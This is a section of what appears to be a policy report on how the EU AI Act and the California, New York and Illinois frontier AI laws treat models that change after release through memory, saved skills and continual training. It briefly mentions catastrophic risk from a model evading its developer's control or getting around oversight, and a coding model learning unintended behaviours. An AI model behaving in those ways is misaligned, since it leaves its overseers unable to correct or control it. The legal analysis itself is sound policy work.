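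Adding memory to the hosted coding assistant changes how the model fits into a system, which is one of the Code's grounds for updating a report if the effect is serious enough. It is less clear whether the provider must finish the update before launch. The rule about deliberate changes applies to changes to a model, and the provider could argue that it changed only the product. But if a model with a new tool is a new version of the model, a model with a memory tool probably is too, so a cautious provider would do the assessment before launch.

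The hundred scripts that the assistant later saves are harder to catch, just as they are under the companies' own frameworks. Signatories must consider a model's ability "to adaptively learn new tasks" as a possible source of systemic risk, so they should think about saved skills at the first assessment. After that, catching the scripts depends on monitoring, and a signatory that runs its own products must monitor the model in those products.

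A firm that adds memory or skills to someone else's model is unlikely to become the model's provider. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that adds its own instructions and document search to GPT-4 and sells the resulting chatbots, and a Swiss firm, Unique AI, whose platform builds agents for banks. Both concluded that they had no duties as model providers because they had not significantly changed the model. The firms made these judgments themselves with their advisers, and one of the article's authors works for the company that advised the IT firm. Still, the judgments fit the guidelines, which measure modification by training computation, because adding memory uses none.

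The Act's rules for systems don't fill this gap. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that general-purpose systems usually lack the initial assessment that high-risk systems undergo, so there is no baseline for judging a later change. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one of the paper's examples, a provider adds tools and planning to a general-purpose assistant. The assistant may then begin to do things that would count as high-risk in a purpose-built product, even though nobody chose to use it that way. CERRE thinks the Commission may need to say who is responsible in such cases.

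### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have committed to the Code, according to Endal and colleagues, while PPC Land reported that Meta would not sign. Meta has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them. The European Commission warns companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information, including about changes they make to a model over its lifecycle. The AI Office could therefore learn more about Meta's updates than about those of companies that signed.

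The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines. Just before enforcement began, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety work matched the Code.

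The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, which is the part relevant to systems that change. The Commission has not named the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, and they appear to be the only enforcement of the model rules made public by early December.

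Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission applies this extension to a model's entire lifecycle. Further training by the same provider does not create a new model, so a model released in early 2025 could apparently keep learning from its users until that deadline without losing the extension.

Neither the guidelines nor the Code seems to have changed since July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since they came out on 18 July 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from 28 October, interprets the Code's existing commitments on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines when technology or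 experience makes this necessary, and that its approach to the one-third threshold may change as firms use more computation to modify models. The Commission could then also clarify whether a firm's nightly updates count together.

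## How does the EU AI Act treat high-risk systems that keep learning?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems address learning after release more directly than its rules for general-purpose models. A high-risk system may keep learning once it is on the market if its provider described and assessed the expected changes beforehand. A change outside that description can require a new assessment. These rules will not apply before December 2027, and most chatbots and coding assistants will probably fall outside them.

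### What makes a system high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or is such a product itself, like the AI in a surgical robot. It can also be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives the example of software that sorts job applicants' CVs.

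A system with a listed purpose is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*. The provider decides this itself and must document its decision before release.

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An outside body normally takes part if the system is a medical device. Among the purposes listed in Annex III, only biometric ones such as face recognition can require an outside body, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),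 which amended the Act in July. A company that makes a hiring tool therefore assesses its own product. The Omnibus also lists the types of AI that outside assessors can qualify to assess, with a separate code for systems that learn from their environment, but a company whose hiring tool learns this way does not have to use one of these assessors.

### The provisions on learning after release

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The preamble describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The definition creates no duties, and the word "may" means it also covers systems that never learn.

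Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification.

Article 43(4) then makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes. A planned change would fall outside Article 3(23)'s definition of a substantial modification anyway, so the exception mainly specifies what the provider of a learning system must document.

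Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of the data it later learns from. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of these loops or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any that remain.

### A hiring tool that updates every week

CERRE illustrates the rules with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Suppose the provider adjusts the tool's weights every weekend, using recruiters' decisions on applications from the past twelve months. The figures in this example are invented.

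Before release, the provider would have to write down what will change (the weights that determine the ranking) and what will stay the same (the type of job, the information the tool uses and the kind of data it learns from). It would also have to set performance limits, a test of every new version against those limits, and a rule for versions that fail. In this example, the provider tests each version on the same 20,000 past applications, half from women and half from men. The tool must shortlist at least 80% of the applicants whom a panel of experienced recruiters judged suitable. The share of women it shortlists, divided by the share of men, must stay between 0.90 and 1.11.

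| Version | Suitable applicants shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed before release | 84% | 0.98 | Complete the conformity assessment |
| Week 10 | 85% | 0.96 | Release it and record the result |
| Week 26 | 87% | 0.92 | Release it and record the result |
| Week 27 | 88% | 0.88 | Hold it back, or assess the system again before release |

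The tool has changed 26 times by week 26 without needing a new assessment, because every version stayed within the limits. The week 27 version is the most accurate so far, but it treats women worse than the documentation allows. Releasing it would be a substantial modification, because the provider did not plan for this change and it affects compliance with the requirements on bias. The provider can avoid a new assessment by keeping the week 26 version in service, but only if it runs the test before the new weights go live. If it tests afterwards, recruiters will already have used a version that nobody had assessed.

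A new assessment would not have to cover everything again. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. The provider would have to reassess accuracy and bias, but probably not how well the tool resists hackers.

A system can change in ways the provider did not document without needing a new assessment. For example, if the provider predicted that each update would alter at most a tenth of the weights, and one update altered a fifth without affecting any test result, the change would be unplanned but would probably not affect compliance.

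The provider also has to compare each version with fixed limits. If it only required each version to score within 0.01 of the previous week's ratio, the ratio could fall from 0.98 to 0.72 in 26 weeks without the tool failing a test. The size of the test also matters. With a shortlisting rate of about 20%, a test on 10,000 women and 10,000 men would measure the ratio to within about 0.055. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 0.17, so a tool that passed the test could easily be outside the limits in real use.

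Some changes need a new assessment whether or not the weights change. In CERRE's main version of the example, the retailer starts using the tool to consider existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. It is less sure about extending the tool to all the retailer's job roles, or lowering the shortlist cut-off through the settings the provider supplies. Lowering the cut-off could alter the tool's risks without any new code or training data.

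The tool would also create a feedback loop, because recruiters mostly see the applicants it shortlists. If an early version undervalues people who took time off to raise children, recruiters will hire few of them, and later versions will learn from records with few such hires. The provider could reduce this effect by shortlisting a small random share of applicants regardless of their scores. To look for bias against an ethnic group or disabled people, the provider would need data that EU privacy law specially protects. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, and the Omnibus extended the permission to deployers.

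### How precisely can a provider foresee what a model will learn?

Providers use continual learning partly to pick up things they did not know in advance, so a strict reading of "determined in advance" would exclude most of it. Under CERRE's more workable reading, improvements from users' feedback can qualify if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of its risk assessment.

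Limits of this kind work well for a tool that only produces rankings, because two or three measurements capture most of what could go wrong. They work less well for a general model. Suppose the provider builds the hiring tool on a large language model that also writes a paragraph about each applicant and answers recruiters' questions. After a few months, those paragraphs might begin to include guesses about which applicants are likely to become pregnant. If the rankings did not change, neither test would detect this, and the provider would need to have anticipated the problem.

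Such side effects are hard to predict. Harmless training made small models less safe in experiments, and Cursor's Composer learned behaviors that its developers had not intended, though none of this evidence comes from hiring tools.

Under the high-risk rules, the provider has to foresee only changes that matter for the tool's assessed purpose, which makes its task easier in one respect. If the model behind a hiring tool gets better at chemistry, that probably doesn't affect the tool's compliance. The exception could work reasonably well for a general model in a narrow product, particularly if the provider restricts which questions the tool will answer. It would work much worse for a general assistant, because the provider would have to set limits for almost everything a person might ask.

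A provider can also choose how wide to make the limits. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment leads to fewer reassessments later. Wider limits should be harder to justify, since the provider has to show that the tool would comply anywhere within them. A ratio of 0.70, for example, would be much harder to defend than 0.90. But no outside body checks a hiring tool before release, so a poorly justified limit could stay in place until a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products, asked to see the documentation.

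A permitted change to one system can also cause problems in another. In a second CERRE example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk that a patient will die or suffer major complications after surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, within the limits set in its documentation, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm system, which its vendor has not changed, now receives scores that follow a different pattern from those in its tests, and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

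The high-risk rules apply to the whole system, not just the model's weights, so changes to stored memory and skill stores may also count as modifications. This is much less certain under the rules for models. CERRE's list of changes that can affect compliance includes new tools, additional data sources, the software that turns a model into an agent, and revised standing instructions. For example, a recruiter might tell the hiring tool that she prefers people who live near the shop, and the tool might save the remark and rank later applicants accordingly. The provider's weekly test would miss this if it used an empty memory. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is also unclear whether the exception covers memory. Either way, the provider would be wise to document what the tool may remember and how a full memory affects its rankings.

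### Would recruiters know what had changed?

Even if every weekly update stays within the limits, the recruiters who use the tool may be relying on an outdated idea of how it works. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) criticize the Act on this point in *Update Opacity*. Hatherley had earlier coined the term for cases in which a system gives a different output for the same input after an update, and even expert users cannot explain why.

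A recruiter who has used the hiring tool for six months may have learned that a score of 70 usually means a strong applicant. After 26 updates, a CV that once scored 70 might score 62. She could then reject someone in September whom she would have interviewed in March, with no reason to suspect that the tool had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the Act's test for a new assessment is too coarse to deal with this, because many permitted changes still affect how far people should rely on a system.

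The Act partly addresses the problem. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the changes that the provider determined in advance, so the retailer should know that the scores may shift and by how much. But a recruiter would not learn from the instructions that the scores had shifted last weekend. Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that the information can be useless in practice if it is in technical documents that a busy user has no time to read.

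They propose that providers compare versions on several aspects of trustworthiness, not just accuracy, and tell users when a change passes a set threshold, even if it is too small to need a new assessment. They do not want providers to announce every update, which would make important changes hard to notice among trivial ones, or to stop updating, since a fixed system can become less accurate as conditions change. In the hiring example, the provider might notify recruiters whenever more than 5% of past applicants would move on or off the shortlist. The provider could calculate this easily, because it already runs the same applications through every version. Setting the threshold would be harder, and different users would need different ones.

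### Guidance on where the line falls

Providers have little official help in deciding whether a change is substantial. The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification, but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The draft guidance it published in May covers only which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, by the lawyers Bollard, King and colleagues (2026).

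Harmonised standards could also help, for example by specifying how to test a system that learns or how much safety margin to leave. A company that follows these technical standards is legally presumed to comply. But the standards for high-risk systems are late, and the European Parliament and Council cited the delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

CERRE's June 2026 paper is meant to influence the missing guidelines. It recommends general criteria, such as whether a change brings new functions that raise risks or significantly affects accuracy, bias or robustness. It also recommends listing the parts of a system that can change and giving examples of changes that do and don't count. Medical device regulators already publish such examples, and the Commission has drafted similar guidance on software updates under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

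CERRE thinks routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, so that companies are not discouraged from improving their products. That would suit the technology companies among its members, but the argument is reasonable, because a provider that needed a new assessment for every bug fix might leave bugs in place. CERRE also suggests periodic checks of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. The authorities would have to weigh the benefit of these checks against the extra work for companies.

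The periodic check would matter more for a product with frequent unplanned updates, each of which looks minor compared with the one before, than for the hiring tool, whose limits are fixed from the start.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III. The Omnibus moved this date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers. It did not change the definition of substantial modification, the exception for learning systems or the rule on feedback loops. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

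Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption could matter a great deal for systems that learn. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

If the retailer's tool first went on sale in November 2027, it is unclear whether its weekly updates would ever count as a significant change in its design. The provider could argue that learning from recruiters was always part of the design and that only the weights have changed. If regulators accepted this, the tool could keep learning for years without written limits, while a competing tool launched in January 2028 would need them from its first day. Regulators could reply that the exemption is for products that stay the same. The preamble of the Omnibus says that the exemption lasts as long as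 the design "remains unchanged", but does not mention learning.

### Are chatbots and coding agents covered?

A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so its provider does not need a conformity assessment. The provider does have to tell people that they are talking to an AI, a duty that became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Most coding agents are not high-risk either, because writing software is not one of the Act's listed high-risk purposes.

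The intended purpose can change this. If a company builds a recruiting tool on a licensed chatbot, as in another of CERRE's examples, the tool is high-risk and the company becomes its provider. A coding agent that a firm sold for rating engineers' performance would probably be high-risk too, because managing workers falls under the Act's employment category. The outcome is much less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary assistant to summarize CVs or compare applicants' skills. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary AI users into providers of high-risk systems.

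The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may make it harder for a general product to stay outside the high-risk rules. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, a system offered for broad use counts as covering high-risk uses unless its provider consistently excludes them. A laboratory could probably do this by banning those uses in its terms and leaving them out of its advertising. The draft was open for comment until 23 July, and the final version may differ.

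If providers exclude those uses, the Act's rules on learning will not apply to the leading general-purpose products. The provider of the hosted coding assistant could update the assistant's weights every night without setting limits in advance, testing for feedback loops or completing a new conformity assessment. The main legal check would be the separate duties on the underlying model, which would still fall on the laboratory that trained it unless the firm running the updates used enough computation to reach the one-third threshold.

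## Do US state frontier laws reach capability gained after release?

State frontier laws only partly cover capability gained after release. California, New York and Illinois each regulate developers of the most powerful general models, and all three laws count training after release towards the compute threshold at which they cover a model. Developers must also publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of such a model, but none of the laws defines that phrase. An assistant that improves through stored memory or saved skills uses no extra training compute, so it could become much more capable without creating any new duty for its developer.

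### Three laws on one template

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that share one core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version, which closely tracks California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records a vote of 110 to none in the state's House.

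All three laws define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains such a model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

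The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users would fall well outside this definition.

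A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. A model card can serve as this report. All three laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the state.

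| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a frontier model | Same as California | Trains, or starts to train, a model with that compute |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same as California |
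| Assessments of internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filling gaps in the law | Yearly recommendations to legislators on three definitions | A state office can write rules | The state can recommend amendments |

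New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition that excludes few models available over the internet.

### A model that crosses the line after release

California counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois use the same words. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets the total as cumulative, which is hard to dispute. The EU guidelines, by contrast, leave it unclear whether compute from another firm's nightly updates is cumulative.

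Suppose a laboratory releases a model that took $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and then adjusts its weights every day using $10^{23}$ operations. After $n$ days the model is over the line if

$$9 \times 10^{25} + n \times 10^{23} > 10^{26}, \quad \text{so} \quad n > 100.$$

After 100 days the total reaches exactly $10^{26}$. The laws apply to models above that figure, so the update on day 101 makes the model a frontier model.

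By the European Commission's rough formula, $10^{23}$ operations a day would train a model with 100 billion weights on about 170 billion tokens a day. At the much lower rate in the earlier EU example, the same model would take decades to cross the line. The cumulative count therefore matters mainly for a developer that trains heavily after release or whose model started just below the line.

The count of operations also depends on what a developer treats as training. When a model learns from users' reactions, it produces many of its own training examples while it serves customers. If the operations used to produce those examples counted, the model would reach the threshold sooner. A developer could reasonably call them ordinary use, and the three laws don't settle whether they count.

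It is unclear whether the laboratory owes a transparency report once its model crosses the threshold. The duty arises when a developer deploys "a new frontier model" or a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model". The day 101 version can't be a modified version of an existing frontier model, because the day 100 version was not a frontier model. A report is therefore due only if the day 101 version counts as new. That seems the better reading, since it is the first version to meet the definition and the laboratory makes it available that morning. The laboratory could reply that the public has been using the product for more than three months and that nothing about it is new.

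A laboratory that planned this would probably become a frontier developer earlier in California and New York, because their definitions include anyone who "intends to use" enough compute. The Illinois definition omits those words. But the transparency report is required only for a frontier model, and the model doesn't become one until day 101. A laboratory that crossed the compute threshold without planning to might not notice unless it kept a running total. California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell that the law will cover them before they begin training or release a model. This is harder for developers to tell when training has no planned end.

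Compute beyond the threshold creates no new duties, even if the laboratory continued at the same rate for another 1,000 days and doubled the total to $2 \times 10^{26}$. The developer has to publish a new report only if a later version is substantially modified.

A different firm that retrains the model would rarely be covered. In California and New York, the firm itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. A start-up that uses $10^{21}$ operations a night to retrain a laboratory's model falls far short. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also reads New York's law as excluding companies that only license, host or build applications on other companies' models. The Illinois wording is looser, and someone could argue that a firm "trains" a frontier model whenever it retrains one that is already over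 the threshold. The legislators probably didn't mean this, since it would cover a small company that adapted a very large open model over a weekend.

### What does "substantially modified" mean?

Each law leaves the developer to define a substantial modification. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. New York's law requires more detail than the other two, but none of the three specifies a minimum amount of change, a test to run, or an earlier version to compare against.

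A company could compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, as Google does, or only with the previous day's, in which case no report might ever be due. The wording allows either rule. A company might even tie the term to its own version numbers, so that a product that kept its name for two years would never count as substantially modified. An attorney general might object that such a rule makes the duty meaningless, but would have to argue from the law's purpose because the text doesn't define the term.

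Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so nobody has to write a test for them. The test matters less for them because their reports need only cover basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had firmer wording, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill defined a "post-training modification" as modifying a covered model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning. Stored memory and saved skills would naturally fit that definition. The bill also treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A developer using $10^{23}$ operations a day would have reached this threshold in 300 days, assuming the daily amounts were counted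 together. SB 53 has no equivalent.

The California Assembly (2025) says SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" and lists what legislators removed to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. In place of that power, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the list does not include "substantially modified".

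Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, has a clearer test. It would let a developer skip certain requirements if the developer did not reasonably foresee any "material difference" in capabilities or risks between the model and one it had already evaluated. This still relies on the developer's judgment, but it specifies what to compare and uses an evaluated model as the baseline, so small changes would count cumulatively.

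A company that must publish its risk assessments whenever it calls a change substantial has a reason to call few changes substantial. Legislators had some reason to leave "substantial" undefined, since any test written into law would soon be out of date and developers know more than legislators about which changes matter. But a fixed minimum, such as a report at least once a year for any model still being trained, would not go out of date.

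New York could still supply a definition. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require developers to compare each version with the last one they reported on. Senator Gounardes, who introduced the RAISE amendments, has another bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028. California's law gives no agency a comparable power.

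### Why memory and saved skills can escape

A coding assistant uses a little computation when it saves a note or a script, but none of it is training. A model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations will still have the same training total after five years of saving scripts. Even if those scripts let it find security flaws that it could not find at release, it would be no closer to counting as a frontier model in any of the three states.

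For a model already above the threshold, the developer would need to treat memory as a modification of the model. One argument for doing so is that California and New York define an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An assistant with memory fits that definition, and its memory affects what it infers.

The rest of the wording supports the opposite reading. A foundation model becomes a frontier model through training, and the laws define deployment as making the model available to others for use or "combination with other software". Memory software seems to fit that description. Switching on memory for a model that customers already use would therefore probably not count as deploying a modified version, and saving a hundred scripts over the following months certainly looks like ordinary use. A company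 can say in its framework that a major new memory feature needs a new report, but the laws don't require it to.

The company that adds the memory often did not train the model. If the provider of the hosted coding assistant licenses its model from a laboratory, the provider is not a frontier developer under Davis Wright Tremaine's reading of the New York law, even after it adds a skill store. The laboratory has not changed the model, so it has no new model to report on.

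Memory can add to the compute count indirectly. If a laboratory later trains on what its products have stored about users, as OpenAI has said it may, the operations used in that training count, but they would be a tiny share of the $10^{26}$ threshold.

### Which broader duties could still reach the change?

These laws use training compute to identify the models they cover, but they define catastrophic risk more broadly, to include risk from the "use" of a frontier model. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If an agent used saved skills to carry out a cyberattack that caused $1 billion in damage, the harm would count if the model had materially contributed to it. So a developer that assesses catastrophic risk honestly has to consider the software people will use with its model.

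The laws are much weaker on when a company must reassess a released model. A framework has to cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The yearly review that all three laws require applies to the framework itself. A company could therefore confirm on time that its framework was up to date without running any new tests on a model it had released two years earlier.

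Still, the company must do what its framework promises. If it commits in its framework to retest its released models every six months and then misses a round, it has broken the law. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Making voluntary promises enforceable is the most useful thing the state laws add for systems that change. It also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law binds them to, and one critic has already accused Anthropic of doing so in California.

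The duty on internal use could catch some changes early. A laboratory's staff often use new features before customers do, and an agent that helps with the company's own research may build up a large skill store. The quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, but the laws do not require a new assessment each quarter. The summaries are also confidential, so a customer with the same product would not learn what they contained.

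Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could matter when a model has changed since release. If a company reports in March that its model cannot give useful help with a cyberattack, daily updates might make that untrue by December. Leaving the dated report on its website is probably not a new statement, but repeating the claim to a customer in December would be. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not help if the company's own tests had already shown the claim was false. A company that had not retested could more easily say that it believed the claim, but whether that belief was reasonable would depend on how much it knew the model had changed.

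### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

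The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The act does not require the auditor to test the model. For a model with daily updates, the value of the audit would depend on what the company wrote in its framework.

Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory's framework commits it to publishing a new transparency report whenever a version scores more than 10% above the last reported version on a set of cyberattack tests. The laboratory ships a new version every day that year and publishes no report after January. An auditor could ask for the test records and might find that the laboratory stopped running the comparison in May, or that the 9 August version scored 12% above the version reported in January. Either would be a deviation that the auditor has to describe, and the public would eventually read about it.

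If the framework instead compared each version with the previous day's, the same records would show that the laboratory had followed its rule all year while its model became far better at cyberattacks. The auditor could still describe this when assessing the laboratory's internal controls. But the act calls for recommendations on how to improve compliance, and the laboratory would already have complied. Likewise, changes to memory would not breach a framework that did not mention memory.

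The audit would work better for continual weight updates than for skill stores. A laboratory that adjusts weights every day has to store and test versions, so an auditor has a record to inspect. Skills saved by a customer's agent may exist only on the customer's computers, which the laboratory's auditor has no right to inspect.

### The four kinds of change under each law

The three laws treat the four kinds of change almost identically. The differences are the Illinois audit and New York's power to write rules, neither of which was in effect in early December 2026.

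| Kind of change | Does it add to the compute count? | Does it require a new transparency report? | What else might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | No | Only if the developer's framework treats it as a substantial modification | In all three states, promises in the framework and summaries on internal use; in Illinois, an audit of those promises |
| Skill store | No | Perhaps when the feature launches, if the framework provides for it; not as skills accumulate | The same duties, if the skills are in the company's own agents; hardly anything if they are in a customer's |
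| Discrete update | Yes, if it involves training; a change to instructions adds nothing | Yes, if the developer judges it substantial | In Illinois, the auditor can check how the developer applied its test; New York could set the test by rule |
| Continual weight updates | Yes, every update | Probably when the model first passes $10^{26}$; afterwards only if the developer judges the change substantial | The same, with a better record to inspect |

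The laws work best for the third row. Companies already publish a model card for most named new versions, and the state laws require the largest developers to do so. Publication is less certain for an update under an old name, since the company decides whether the update was substantial.

### Could federal law replace these rules?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the previous year's attempts to override them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a legislative framework in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting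 state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, bears more directly on the frontier laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and it covers only developers that train models above $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In that form, it could prevent a state from adding its own definition of a substantial modification.

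On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Under that version the Illinois audit should remain in force if the federal act had no equally strong audit. It would be harder to judge whether a New York rule on modified models was "more protective" than a federal rule with a different trigger, for instance if one required a report every six months and the other required one after a measured gain in capability. The sponsors had not released the full text by 29 November.

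The technology industry wants one national standard. Its case has some force here, since a developer that ships daily updates would not want to apply three tests for when a version counts as substantially modified. For now, a developer can write one test and use it in all three states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a provision in the proposed federal act that would override state law for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but states may still move faster than Congress.

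## Can monitoring and incident reporting catch what an assessment misses?

Monitoring can make up for an outdated assessment when a change shows up in something the developer is tracking. It works much less well for new dangerous capabilities, because a system can have one for months before anyone uses it to cause harm. Incident-reporting laws add little here, since most require a report only after someone has been harmed.

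### The case for relying on monitoring

Testers have limited time, and after release millions of people try things that no tester thought of. A developer that monitors this use can find problems that testing could not, and it can fix a hosted product for everyone within hours. If the system keeps changing, monitoring also shows how the current version behaves, with whatever memories and skills it now has.

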